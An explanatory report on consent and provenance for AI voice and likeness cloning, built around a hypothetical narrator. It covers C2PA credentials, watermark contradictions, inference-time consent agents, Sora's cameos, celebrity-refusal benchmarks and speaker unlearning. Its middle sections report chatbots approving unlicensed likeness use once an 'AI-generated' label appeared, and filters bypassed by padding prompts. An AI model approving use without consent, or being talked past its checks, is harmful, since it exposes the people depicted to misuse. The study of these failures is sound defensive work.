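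Platforms routinely convert uploads into their own formats and sizes. After conversion, the audio no longer matches its hash, even if nobody can hear a difference. A platform could solve this by signing a new manifest that lists the uploaded file as the parent, and C2PA has defined an action for such conversions. Credentials are therefore lost mostly because platforms have not built this step.

In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an OpenAI Sora video with a Content Credential to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real. A test of one video can't show how often platforms fail, and they may have changed their systems since. But the conditions were close to ideal, because the generator had attached the credential and nobody had tried to hide it.

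Many files are created without a provenance record. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He et al., 2026) cites a survey of AI image generators which found that 18% supported C2PA-style labelling and 38% had adequate watermarking. Laws that require companies to label AI content may raise both figures, but a label does little for listeners if it disappears when the file is uploaded.

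### Finding a lost record

A file that has lost its manifest may still contain enough information to find the manifest, using either of two methods that C2PA calls soft bindings. An invisible watermark is a faint signal hidden in the sound or picture, which can carry an identifying number. A fingerprint is a summary computed from the content, designed so that near-identical copies give similar results. An ordinary hash wouldn't work, because re-encoding the file changes the hash completely.

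For Ferrer's audiobook, recovery would work like this:

1. Before release, the publisher adds a watermark to each chapter and stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository.
2. A listener finds a chapter with no manifest and runs software that reads the watermark.
3. The software sends the number to the repository, which returns the manifest.
4. The software computes the chapter's fingerprint and compares it with the one in the manifest, in case somebody has copied the watermark onto a different recording.

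If the chapter has no watermark, the software can search by fingerprint alone. Because this finds approximate matches, C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

Simmons and Winograd (2024) explain in *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* why a watermark should not count as proof by itself. They designed a similar scheme for television news at the company Verance, and assumed that anyone handling the video could alter or remove the watermark. In their scheme, the watermark only points to a manifest, and the manifest's signature provides the trust. If the manifest does not match the uploaded clip, the platform can fetch the broadcaster's original and compare the two, or post a link to it. This distinguishes a harmless conversion from a doctored interview better than a warning alone. Simmons and Winograd worry that frequent warnings about harmless changes would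 teach people to ignore them.

Recovery requires everyone to cooperate, from the publisher that stores the manifest to the app that looks it up. A soft binding also finds only copies of registered files, a limit that matters more for voices than for news footage. If a stranger uses Ferrer's cloned voice to read a new script, the recording has no registered original, so its fingerprint will match nothing in the repository.

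### When the record and the watermark contradict each other

Watermarks can also contradict the records they help to recover. A company may watermark an image or voice it generates as AI-made, and a program that later edits the file may sign a record that doesn't mention AI. Both the watermark and the record still pass verification. Nemecek and colleagues call this an "Integrity Clash" and measured how easily it arises.

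Researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL and gave each a 256-bit watermark, using Meta's Pixel Seal. They then attached one of two signed records to copies of the images, without breaking any cryptography. The honest record stated that an AI model had created the image. The misleading one described an edit in a photo program and did not mention AI. On the Content Credentials Verify website, the same image appeared as AI-generated with the honest record and as human-edited with the misleading one. The site's only warning was that the researchers' home-made certificate was not on its trust list. It did not check the watermark.

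The researchers' remedy is to read both signals and compare them. They counted a watermark as present if the software recovered more than 75% of its bits correctly, since guessing would get about half. Their test used seven versions of the 500 images, 3,500 in all:

| Version | Bits recovered, on average | Result of reading both signals |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark, no record | 50.2% | No information |
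| Watermark only | 99.9% | AI-made, no record |
| Watermark and honest record | 99.9% | AI-made, and disclosed |
| Watermark and misleading record | 99.9% | Contradiction |
| The same, after compression | 99.8% | Contradiction |
| The same, after cropping and resizing | At least 90.2% in every image | Contradiction |
| The same, after a simulated screenshot | At least 90.6% in every image | Contradiction |

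The combined check classified all 3,500 images correctly. Comparing the two signals takes only a simple rule, so the perfect score mainly shows that this watermark survives mild processing. The researchers also knew which watermark to look for, whereas a listener's app would need detectors from every company whose models might have made the file. The researchers cite attacks that remove watermarks or transplant them onto other images, so a determined forger could defeat the check or make a genuine recording look synthetic.

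Nemecek and colleagues trace the problem to the specification, which they say does not require signers to disclose AI generation. C2PA's guidance is stricter: developers are told to state the source type when a program creates new content, and the July white paper includes that field in the minimum for a newly generated AI file. In version 2.3, C2PA also tells validators to look for an entry describing how the file began. The researchers' misleading template listed only an edit, so a strict validator might have rejected it. But this rule only checks that the entry is present, and a signature check cannot verify that it is true. The signing program is a better place to catch the omission, and the researchers propose that it look for an existing watermark before issuing a record.

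The study covers only images, but the same sequence is plausible for speech. A cloning service could watermark a clip of Ferrer's voice, and an audio editor could then sign it as an ordinary human recording. Listeners would see a valid credential and believe that she had spoken the words. If the watermark survived, checking it against the credential would expose the clip. If it did not, the false credential would be the only evidence left, which Nemecek and colleagues consider arguably more dangerous than a contradiction between the two.

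## Checking permission before the AI generates anything

Content Credentials describe a file that already exists. A cloning service could instead compare each request with Lucía Ferrer's terms before it produces any sound, and refuse to make the unauthorised car advertisement. The check would happen at inference, each time somebody uses the finished model.

### Why ask at inference

Hutiri and colleagues argue that consent to training gives people too little control. A musician who licenses her back catalogue for training decides once, and after that she can't choose what users ask the model for, where they publish the results or how long the developer keeps the model in service. She has to trust the developer to keep its promises indefinitely. The fee may also not reflect what she gives up, because a song's value to listeners has no direct relation to its value as training data.

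At inference, requests arrive one at a time, so software can compare each one with the artist's conditions. Many AI companies already screen prompts at this point, but mainly to block things. A block also turns away customers whom the artist would gladly have licensed. Hutiri and colleagues want the check to be able to approve those customers and charge them. An artist could then earn a fee for training, a payment for each use and a share of the revenue when users distribute the result. (Sony owns a large music catalogue, so it would benefit from such a market.)

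The argument for checking permission at inference is stronger for voices than for songs. A quick clone involves no training, so Ferrer's ban on training would not stop a stranger from making one, but this check might. It could not undo training that a developer had already done without permission, and Hutiri and colleagues treat consent to training as a separate decision.

### A song in Grimes's voice

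The Sony AI design has two AI agents and a database. The User Intent Agent talks to the customer, works out what they want and identifies any specific people or works the request mentions. The Opt-in Agent looks up the permissions for each and decides whether the request satisfies them. The Consent Registry stores the permissions, and the system treats anyone missing from it as having refused.

The request and the permission have to use the same vocabulary, so Hutiri and colleagues break every request into parts. A descriptor is the main thing the user wants, such as a song. A transformation changes it, such as by putting it in someone's voice. Qualifiers cover details such as the purpose, the platform and the sound quality. Descriptors and transformations can be generic, like "anime", or specific, like a named artist, and only specific ones have an owner the system can look up. A descriptor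 can also be original, meaning the user supplied it.

Their example is based on a real pilot in which the musician Grimes, with the companies CreateSafe and TuneCore, let other people use her voice. A user asks for a song made from "Rolling in the Deep" with Grimes's voice, and the system handles the request like this:

1. The User Intent Agent extracts the song as a specific descriptor and Grimes's voice as a specific transformation.
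2. The Opt-in Agent identifies one as a song and the other as an artist, and queries the registry about both.
3. The registry returns nothing for the song. For Grimes it returns permission to use her voice and to combine it with original material.
4. The Opt-in Agent refuses, because Grimes's entry contains no permission to transform existing works. The song's missing entry would also have been enough to stop the request.
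5. The User Intent Agent explains the refusal and suggests a request that would pass, such as one with the user's own recording and lyrics.

If the request had passed, the system would have generated the song, logged the decision and any later downloads, and made Grimes eligible for payment. She could also change or end her permission, set a time limit and ask for a report on who had queried the registry about her.

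Ferrer's licence would fare less well in some cases:

| Request | What the software can tell | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's editor asks for chapter two of a Spanish novel in March 2027 | Named voice, licensed customer, permitted purpose | Generates |
| The editor pastes in a car commercial | The script is obviously an advertisement | Refuses |
| The editor asks for a thirty-second extract, which the marketing team later runs as an advertisement | It looks like ordinary narration | Generates |
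| A stranger uploads a minute of her audiobook, without naming her, and asks for a car commercial | The user supplied an unnamed recording | Generates |

The extract gets through because the request contains no information about how the publisher will use it. Hutiri and colleagues would have the system establish how the user intends to share the output, which helps when the user is honest. If the user lies, the log at least gives Ferrer evidence.

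The stranger gets through because the system is designed to assume consent for original material. This is sensible when a songwriter uploads her own song, but in voice cloning it misses the most common kind of abuse, in which an impostor uploads a recording of someone else's voice. To catch this, a cloning service would have to compare each uploaded voice with every voice in the registry. At that scale the problem of sound-alikes gets worse, because each upload has many more chances to resemble somebody.

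Hutiri and colleagues list other difficulties. Several people may own rights in one work and disagree. Nobody can consent on behalf of a whole genre, so there is no owner to ask when someone requests "a jazz song". The registry needs industry support, an operator everyone accepts and rules that work across legal systems. Researchers have yet to establish how accurately agents can verify permissions, and users will try to trick the agents. Well-known artists would probably get most of the requests. Some creative workers reject AI in their field altogether, and a perfect consent check would not help them if AI-generated work took over their market. The Grimes example is an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such agents would get the answer right.

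### Five AI systems as gatekeepers

Ren tested whether an AI system that receives a clear licence record will follow it. Between 22 and 24 November 2026, Ren ran 1,014 tests on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi through their public websites. In each test the system received a picture of Ren, a licence record and a request from an invented company's marketing team to use Ren's likeness for a speaker portrait in a conference programme or a paid skincare advertisement. Ren ran each combination three times, each time in a new conversation.

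In most tests, the system acted as the review step of an image platform. The prompt stated the rule that the company could use a real person's likeness only if that person had given authorisation that was valid at the time and covered the purpose. The system had to allow the request, block it or ask for verification. In other tests, Ren left out the rule, and the marketing team asked for a caption and a written brief for an image generator, with the licence record attached for reference.

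| Licence record | Correct decision | Approved, with the rule | Brief written, without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted for this purpose | Allow | 60 of 60 | 15 of 15 |
| No record found | Ask for verification | 0 of 60 | 4 of 15 |
| Refused for this purpose | Block | 0 of 60 | 0 of 15 |
| Granted only for the other purpose | Block | 0 of 60 | 3 of 15 |
| Granted, then withdrawn | Block | 0 of 60 | 0 of 15 |
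| No record, but the requester reports verbal permission | Ask for verification | 0 of 60 | 5 of 15 |

Ren repeated the test with a more conversational wording of the rule, in Chinese on the two Chinese systems, and with an edited photograph. Across all these versions, the systems approved none of 540 requests that lacked a valid permission. If the tests had been independent, no errors in 540 requests would suggest an error rate below about 0.6% (using the common rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of trials). But Ren reused the same few pictures and records, so the result is weak evidence about other people's faces or messier requests.

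The systems differed in how they handled missing permission. When the record was absent or the requester reported verbal permission, ChatGPT asked for verification in 23 of 24 tests and Claude in 12. Gemini, Qwen and Kimi asked in only 5 to 7 and otherwise blocked the request. Both responses protect the person in the picture, but someone who earns a living from licences may lose a client if the system refuses outright when the client only needed to ask for permission.

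Without the rule, the systems wrote the advertising brief in 12 of 75 tests where the company had no valid permission. ChatGPT wrote nine of the 12, each with a warning about the licence, but a warning doesn't achieve much when the finished brief comes with it. A company that uses an AI system to check permission should therefore include the rule in every request and not rely on the system's default behaviour. No system wrote the brief when the record showed a refusal or a withdrawal, so people who object have good reason to register a refusal.

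### Why an "AI-generated" label weakened the check

Ren then added a provenance record, a short text imitating the summary of a Content Credential. It included the picture's origin, whether AI had made it and a note that the signature was valid. The rule and the licence records stayed the same, so the new text should not have changed any decision.

When the company had no licence and the prompt contained no provenance record, the systems approved 0 of 29 requests (one further test failed for technical reasons). With a provenance record, they approved 5 of 30. When the record also named the company as copyright holder of the image file, they approved 8 of 30.

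All 13 wrong approvals involved the portrait that ChatGPT had generated from Ren's photograph, rising from 0 of 14 to 5 of 15 and then 8 of 15. The original photograph, whose record described a camera capture, had no wrong approvals. Each time, the systems said that AI had generated the image, so it did not show a real person and the likeness rule did not apply. But the portrait was recognisably Ren, and the licence record referred to "the person shown in the attached image".

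Nine of the 13 erroneous responses marked the use as not authorised but approved it anyway, so the systems had not treated the provenance record as a licence. They treated the missing licence as irrelevant on the grounds that there was no person to ask. Ownership of the file made this worse, even though copyright in a picture does not give anyone the right to use the face in it. An explicit refusal still worked, and the systems approved none of the 30 requests that had both a provenance record and a refusal on file. Claude made none of the 13 errors, but it also requested verification in two tests where Ren had granted permission.

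Without the rule, the systems wrote the advertising material in 16 of 30 tests that had a provenance record but no licence. The comparison is rougher here because Ren ran the matching test without a provenance record only on the photograph, where adding the record raised the count from 4 of 15 to 6 of 15. For the AI-generated portrait, the count with the record was 10 of 15.

This error could become serious because lawmakers and technical bodies want companies to label AI-generated media, and every clone of Ferrer, licensed or not, would carry that label. If a gatekeeper took the label to mean that no real person was involved, honest labelling would make her voice easier to misuse. Ren's remedy is to state in the policy that it covers every depiction of an identifiable person, including AI-generated and edited ones, and to have the reviewer establish whose likeness is involved before considering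 where the file came from.

The experiment has only one subject and one AI-generated portrait. Ren supplied the records as text, so no system had to check a real signature. The systems made decisions or wrote briefs but did not generate images, and Ren did not test voices or public figures. An AI agent made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, entered the prompts and collected the answers. The agent also proposed the scores for the tests without a rule, and Ren alone checked those scores. Ren concludes that the error exists but draws no conclusion about how common it is.

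The test was also easier than a real gatekeeper's job. Ren gave each system the right record for the right person, whereas a cloning service would first have to work out that the voice belonged to Ferrer. According to benchmarks Ren cites, AI agents often overstep their permissions when they act for users in less tidy situations. Ordinary code could reduce the risk by checking the dates, the withdrawals and the customer's identity, with an AI system used only where judgement is necessary, such as deciding whether a script is an advertisement.

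### What happened with Sora's cameos

OpenAI's video app Sora was probably the largest public trial of checking consent before generation. OpenAI launched it by invitation only on 30 September 2025, and its model produced short videos with sound. 9to5Mac reported that the app soon topped the App Store in the United States and Canada. Users could let others put them into videos by creating a "cameo", which OpenAI later renamed a "character".

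To make a cameo, users followed instructions designed to prevent impersonation, filming themselves from several angles and recording their voices, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). They then chose who else could use it. When OpenAI extended cameos to pets and invented characters, the options were "only me", "people I approve", "mutuals" and "everyone", as Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* reported.

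After that, Sora notified owners when somebody used their cameo. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), owners could see every video that included it, even other users' drafts, and could delete those videos or revoke access at any time. By comparison, ElevenLabs' Voice Library offers voice owners only usage figures.

In its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would not generate public figures from text prompts and would block videos of real people who had not consented through a cameo. Software screened each prompt before generation, and more software then checked the video frames and a transcript of the audio. A transcript does not capture how a voice sounds, and the system card does not mention comparing voices.

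Three things went wrong in the first weeks, each for a different reason.

Users of OpenAI's Sora 2 generated the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice without his permission. OpenAI had a sound rule but failed to enforce it. Cranston reported the videos to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October 2025 he, OpenAI, the union and several talent agencies issued a joint statement, reproduced in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). It said that OpenAI had required opt-in from the start and regretted these "unintentional generations". The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent* reports that OpenAI strengthened its guardrails and promised to handle complaints quickly.

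It is hard to judge how often the filters failed, before or after that change. OpenAI's outside testers had probed the use of people's likenesses before the launch, but the system card reports results for six categories of harmful content, none of which covers ordinary videos of people who have not consented. The closest is sexual content that uses a person's likeness. The filters caught 98.4% of the videos that broke this rule and wrongly blocked 2.4% of the harmless ones. Ordinary scenes of a famous actor may well be harder to catch than nudity.

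Users could make videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and saying racist things because OpenAI permitted videos of historical figures, so better filters would not have prevented them. About three weeks after the launch, OpenAI blocked King at his estate's request. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*, the company said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures but that estates should have ultimate control.

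OpenAI's free speech argument has some merit. If heirs had to approve every depiction in advance, they could stop satire and unflattering history along with the abuse. But OpenAI's eventual opt-out rule favours well-known, well-organised families. King's estate got a block and a joint statement, while Robin Williams's daughter, whose father also appeared in many of the videos, resorted to asking strangers on Instagram to stop sending them to her.

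The remaining failure affected people who had consented. Cameo owners could choose who used their likeness but at first had almost no control over what those people did with it, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI added restrictions in October, and by the following March owners could switch on stricter limits on embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. In Ferrer's terms, OpenAI let people specify the permitted users first and the permitted uses only later. Software has to classify what is embarrassing, so enforcing a person's wishes again depends on how well a filter works.

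OpenAI changed its approach to fictional characters in the same month. United Talent Agency stressed control and compensation for artists in a statement quoted by MPR News (2025). In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised character owners more detailed control, similar to the opt-in for likeness, so the cameo became a model for other permissions within weeks despite its problems.

### How OpenAI relaxed the check, and why Sora closed

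At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of photographs that showed realistic people. By 23 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could make videos from photographs of family and friends after declaring that the people in them had consented. OpenAI applied stricter content filters to these videos than to cameos and watermarked every one that users shared.

The change put two different standards of proof in the same app. People who made a cameo had to show their own face and voice, while people who uploaded a photograph of someone else only had to declare that they had permission, a kind of declaration Consumer Reports had found inadequate for voice cloning a year earlier. There is a reasonable case for the looser rule, since asking a grandmother to record a cameo before her family animates a birthday photograph would be a nuisance. The stricter filters may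 also have caught the worst abuse, but they checked the content of the video, not whether the person in it had agreed.

OpenAI shut Sora down soon afterwards, announcing the closure in March and ending the app on 26 April 2026. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the closure to the amount of computing power Sora used. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* described it as part of a cull of "server-intensive" side projects. The likeness disputes had harmed Sora's reputation, but there is little reason to think they caused the closure, so it is poor evidence about whether cameos could have worked.

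### How often image models refuse to depict a celebrity

Sora's filters were hidden from outsiders, but researchers can send the same prompts to many systems and count the refusals. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 14 image models this way in March 2026. Eleven were proprietary services, and three were open-weight models the researchers ran themselves. The team, mostly from Sony AI, wrote 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, fictional characters and logos, with 414 of the prompts concerning celebrities.

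Each celebrity appeared in nine prompts. One gave only the name and occupation, two added a description to the name, and the other six described the person without naming them, in sentences or keywords. The researchers counted a refusal whenever the service returned its code for blocked content. Another AI model decided whether each returned image contained a recognisable person, character or logo.

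The three strictest models, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity or a fictional character. Descriptions without a name were much less likely to trigger a refusal. The table gives the results for a selection of models when the prompt described a celebrity in about 30 words:

| Model | Refused, all 1,809 prompts | Refused, celebrity described | Recognisable image, celebrity described |
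|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 18% | 4% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 3% | 4% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 0% | 2% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 5% | 10% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 39% | 12% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (hosted) | 1% | 1% | 16% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open-weight) | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| FLUX.1-dev (open-weight) | 0% | 0% | 1% |

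Runway's model refused almost every prompt that named a celebrity but none of these descriptions, which suggests that it uses a blocklist that mainly searches for names. Google's published guidelines for Imagen mention celebrity safeguards on both prompts and images, yet neither Imagen version refused more than about 5% of celebrity prompts.

Celebrities had the lowest rate of recognisable images of any category, but guardrails may not be the main reason. FLUX.1-dev refused nothing and still produced a recognisable celebrity in just 1% of cases. The description of the actor Daniel Craig mentions a tall, lean man with short dark hair and piercing blue eyes, which fits many men. Hoag and colleagues suggest that developers may also have removed celebrities from the training data or altered faces in the output. In the results they showed for Craig, which covered four of the prompt types, including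 those with his name, 19 of 56 attempts gave a recognisable image and only seven ended in a refusal.

The measurements are approximate. The model that judged whether an image was recognisable was right 68% of the time on a separate set of labelled images. A refusal code doesn't show whether a name, a description or the finished image triggered it. The companies may also have changed their filters since March.

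The results probably overstate how well blocking would protect someone like Ferrer. The list of celebrities came from a language model, so even the "less mainstream" ones were famous enough to be in its training data. A company can put Daniel Craig on a blocklist, but it has no reason to add a narrator it has never heard of. The benchmark also measures only whether a model blocks a name, not whether the person has consented. If Craig licensed his face to an advertiser, a model that blocked his name would prevent the licensed use and still score as safer than one that allowed it.

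### Why open-weight models can skip the check

A consent check is normally a separate program that the hosting company runs before or after the model, so it doesn't run when people download an open-weight model and use it on their own computers. Even if the developer included code to query a consent registry, the user could delete it.

In the benchmark, the three open-weight models refused none of the 1,809 prompts, and Stability AI's hosted models refused about 1%. Hosting a model therefore allows a strict check but doesn't make one likely.

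Developers can also try to build the restriction into the model. Leaving a celebrity's photographs out of the training data may work for images, since a model can't easily draw someone whose name it has never associated with a face. It doesn't help with quick voice cloning, where the user supplies the voice and the model doesn't need to have been trained on it. Another option is to ship a filter with the model. Hoag and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers easily bypassed the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by padding their prompts with extra details. That filter did not restrict images of politicians at all.

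Checks on hosted services are still useful. Many people who would misuse a voice on impulse won't install a speech model to do it, and businesses that want to respect performers' terms need a system that catches their own mistakes. Ferrer's publisher, for example, could agree in its contract to run its clone of her voice only on a service that checks every script against her licence. But if a stranger clones her voice on his own computer, no registry will receive a query, and she will learn of it only if somebody finds the recording.

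## Withdrawing consent after the AI has learned or produced something

If Lucía Ferrer changes her mind about her clone, a check before generation can apply her decision to the next request. AI systems did this reliably in Ren's test when the record showed a withdrawn licence. By then, though, customers may have the clone in their accounts, recordings may be on sale, and the company may have trained its general speech model on her uploads.

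| What withdrawal might reach | What a company can do | What ElevenLabs' terms provide |
|---|---|---|
| New requests | Refuse them at once | Existing users of a shared voice keep access during a notice period |
| The stored clone | Delete it | The owner can request deletion, but the notice period still applies to a shared voice |
| Copies that customers hold | Cut off online access, but not downloaded copies | Access ends with the notice period |
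| Finished recordings | Stop hosting them, but not recall downloads | Customers can go on using them |
| What a general model learned | Retrain it, alter it or filter its output | An opt-out that leaves earlier training untouched |

Deleting a hosted clone is technically simple because the file sits on the company's own servers, so the delay comes from the contract. Finished recordings and general models are harder to deal with, whatever the contract provides.

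### From the request to the last permitted recording

Suppose Ferrer had shared her clone in the Voice Library after all, with a notice period of 30 days. On 1 September 2027 she hears it in a car commercial and removes it the same day. Under the Voice Library Addendum from ElevenLabs, customers who added the voice before she removed it can go on using it for 30 days from the date of her decision. ACE Studio has almost the same rule, but sets the period at 180 days for everyone. This calendar counts 1 September as the first day:

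| Date | 30 days' notice | 180 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2027 | Ferrer removes the voice | Ferrer removes the voice |
| 30 September 2027 | Last day for new recordings | Existing users can still generate |
| 31 December 2027 | Old recordings stay in use | Existing users can still generate |
| 27 February 2028 | Old recordings stay in use | Last day for new recordings |

Ferrer wanted every use to end on 31 December 2027. To stop new recordings by then, she would have to remove the voice by 2 December under the shorter period or by 5 July under the longer one. Both companies let older recordings continue to exist, and neither sets a date by which a customer must take a commercial off the air.

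ElevenLabs says the notice period gives customers time to move to another voice. That is a fair reason if a company's phone line uses Ferrer's voice all day. The car manufacturer has no such service to keep running, but it could spend September generating commercials for the next five years, because the Addendum does not limit how much customers generate during the notice period. Limiting each customer to their usual monthly volume would keep the phone line running and prevent stockpiling.

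Owners choose the notice period when they share a voice, and they can later lengthen it but not shorten it. Because a longer period can earn a higher rate, ElevenLabs in effect pays owners to give up the option to withdraw quickly, and owners have to decide before they know how customers will use the voice.

### Copies on other people's computers

A company can't disable a copy that someone has downloaded. The *Unmute Voice Donation Project Privacy Policy* from Kyutai, a nonprofit AI lab in Paris, addresses this problem. Kyutai asks volunteers for separate permission to train its speech models on their recordings and to publish the recordings in an open dataset. If a volunteer withdraws, Kyutai deletes the recordings from its own database and the published dataset. Its rules require people who downloaded the dataset to check regularly for withdrawals.

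Kyutai is unusually candid that it cannot guarantee these people will stop. It warns volunteers that strangers might make their voices say things they never said, and advises anyone who objects to that not to take part. Volunteers can therefore rely only on their initial decision about whether to join, because a later withdrawal depends on strangers choosing to honor it. The policy promises to delete recordings and data from Kyutai's databases, but does not mention altering models that have already learned from them.

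Ferrer would face the same difficulty if her publisher made the slower kind of clone from an open-weight model on its own computers. Her contract should then require the publisher to delete the clone and all backups when the licence ends, and to confirm this in writing. She could not recall finished audio files either. Revoking the certificate used to sign a chapter would cast doubt on the signing key but would not withdraw her consent to the recording.

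### Rights to train that outlast the clone

Outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, deleting a voice clone does not end ElevenLabs' rights over the recordings used to make it. The company's *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026) give it a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to what customers upload and generate, expressly including their voices. ElevenLabs may use this material to improve its services and develop new products, but it promises not to commercialise a voice on a standalone basis without permission.

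ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2024) gives European customers milder wording. It limits the licence to the period set out in the terms and allows withdrawal where the terms, the Voice Library Addendum or the law provides for it.

ElevenLabs lets customers everywhere opt out of training, but it describes the effect in two ways. Under both sets of terms, the company stops using a customer's content to improve its services once staff have processed the request, though earlier uses and their results stand. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) says that the opt-out applies only to data provided after the customer submits the request. If Ferrer uploaded three hours of speech in January and opted out in September, ElevenLabs should stop training on the January recordings under the terms, but could apparently continue under the policy. The safest course is to opt out before uploading anything, and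 to ask for deletion of any recordings already uploaded.

This affects the ban on training in Ferrer's original licence. She makes a professional clone in her own account, so she herself permits the company to train on her recordings unless she opts out. The publisher generates the chapters in its own account, so it must opt out too. If either forgets, they unintentionally defeat the contract's ban on training.

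ElevenLabs says it aims to separate training recordings from anything that could reasonably identify the speaker. This can remove Ferrer's name and account details, but the recording still contains Ferrer's voice. Under its policy, ElevenLabs keeps data it generates about a voice for no more than three years after the person's last contact with the company, unless the law requires longer.

### Why a model can copy someone it never heard

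Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. The most thorough way is to delete the person's recordings and retrain the model from scratch. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that this barely helps with voice cloning.

Researchers trained VoiceBox, a speech model that clones a voice from three seconds of audio, on about 50,000 hours of English speech from about 7,000 people. They then trained another copy without the recordings of ten randomly chosen speakers. They compared speaker embeddings to measure how closely the clones matched the speakers' real voices. Two real recordings of the same person scored 0.66 on average, and recordings of different people scored 0.09. Clones of the ten speakers scored 0.708 when the model had trained on their recordings and 0.687 when it had not.

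A quick-cloning model learns from its training data how to clone voices in general, and the user's sample supplies the particular voice. Deleting Ferrer's recordings from that data removes one example of how voices vary, but a stranger can still clone her voice by uploading three seconds of it. A developer could therefore fully obey her ban on training and still sell a product that clones her voice.

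### Training a model not to copy one voice

Kim and colleagues therefore did the opposite of deleting data. They used recordings of the people who wanted to be forgotten to train the model to respond to them differently. Their method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning, works like this:

1. The original model reads a text aloud without any voice sample. It makes up a voice, which changes each time.
2. A copy of the model receives the same text together with a recording of the person to forget.
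3. Training pushes the copy to produce the made-up voice instead of the person's.
4. In the same run, the copy keeps practising normal cloning on everyone else.

The training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

loss = 0.2 × (error on other speakers) + 0.8 × (error on forgotten speakers)

The made-up voice has to vary. If the model simply raised Ferrer's pitch, anyone could lower it again and recover her voice.

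The researchers measured similarity to the sample and the word error rate, the percentage of words that speech recognition software gets wrong when it transcribes the result:

| Model | Similarity, forgotten speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Word errors, forgotten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Pushed away from its old output | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
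| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

A score of 0.169 is at the high end of the normal range for two different people. Similarity is not enough by itself, as the third row shows. The researchers trained that model to move away from its previous answers, and it also stopped cloning the ten speakers, but mainly because it produced noise.

Ratings from twenty-five listeners agreed with the software's results. On a five-point scale, they rated the forgotten speakers' clones 4.44 for similarity before unlearning and 1.28 after it. The method also worked on a speaker whom the original model had never trained on, which is the situation of most people who might ask to be forgotten. It had little effect on other speakers who resembled one of the ten, whose cloning similarity fell only from 0.637 to 0.622. That is encouraging for a woman who sounds like Ferrer and wants to license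 her own voice.

The researchers' own measure of randomness is less informative because it hardly separates success from failure. It approaches 1 when the model's voices for forgotten speakers vary as much as the voices it makes up. It rose to 0.871 from 0.846 for the original model, which copied people faithfully.

Kim and colleagues also tried to undo the unlearning. Further training with 15 minutes of audio from each forgotten speaker brought similarity back to 0.735, although the model then cloned other people badly. With one minute each, the attempt failed. The researchers do not count the 15-minute result as a real recovery, because the attacker has effectively built a new model for particular speakers and could have started from any other speech model. They are right about that, but it does not protect Ferrer, whose audiobooks give an attacker hours of material.

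### What later studies found

Making a model forget one group of people in one experiment is easier than handling requests that arrive over years. *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier study, tests what happens when requests are processed one after another. Each new request brought back the voices the model had previously forgotten. This happened because the part of the training that preserves normal cloning strengthens the model's general cloning skill, which includes copying the people who left.

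A company could prevent this by unlearning everyone's recordings again each time, but it would have to keep the recordings of the people who had asked it to delete them. The researchers call this conflict the data retention paradox.

Their alternative, CORTIS, changes only the parameters that matter most for the new person and least for everyone else. It also removes from each update any movement along the directions used to forget earlier people:

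δ′ = δ − U Uᵀ δ

Here δ is the planned update and U holds the directions of earlier unlearning. With two parameters, if earlier unlearning changed only the first, a planned update of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). After five requests, every forgotten speaker's similarity was below 0.18. Five requests is a small number for a company with millions of users. CORTIS also still stores mathematical summaries of each earlier unlearning run, and a regulator might ask whether those are personal data too.

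*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) describes TruS, a system that does not require retraining the model. TruS averages the model's internal activity over 30 other speakers, finds how the protected person's voice differs from that average, and subtracts most of the difference while the model is generating speech. It needs only one recording of the person, and other people's clones do not change. For ten people the model had never trained on, similarity between the cloned and real voices fell from 0.668 to 0.488.

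That reduction is modest, and Lee and colleagues also found weaker results for Teacher-Guided Unlearning when they rebuilt it on a different speech model. Similarity for forgotten speakers fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, and the model became worse at cloning other people. The retraining took 430 hours on two graphics processors, so a company could hardly repeat it for each request.

Suppressing more voices is harder. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, tried to suppress 1, 15 and 100 voices in another model, StyleTTS2. They compared altering the model with using filters that replace a protected person's sample before the model receives it. The scores below show how well each approach separated protected speakers from everyone else, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

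| Voices to suppress | Original model | Automatic filter | Filter that always knows the speaker | Best altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
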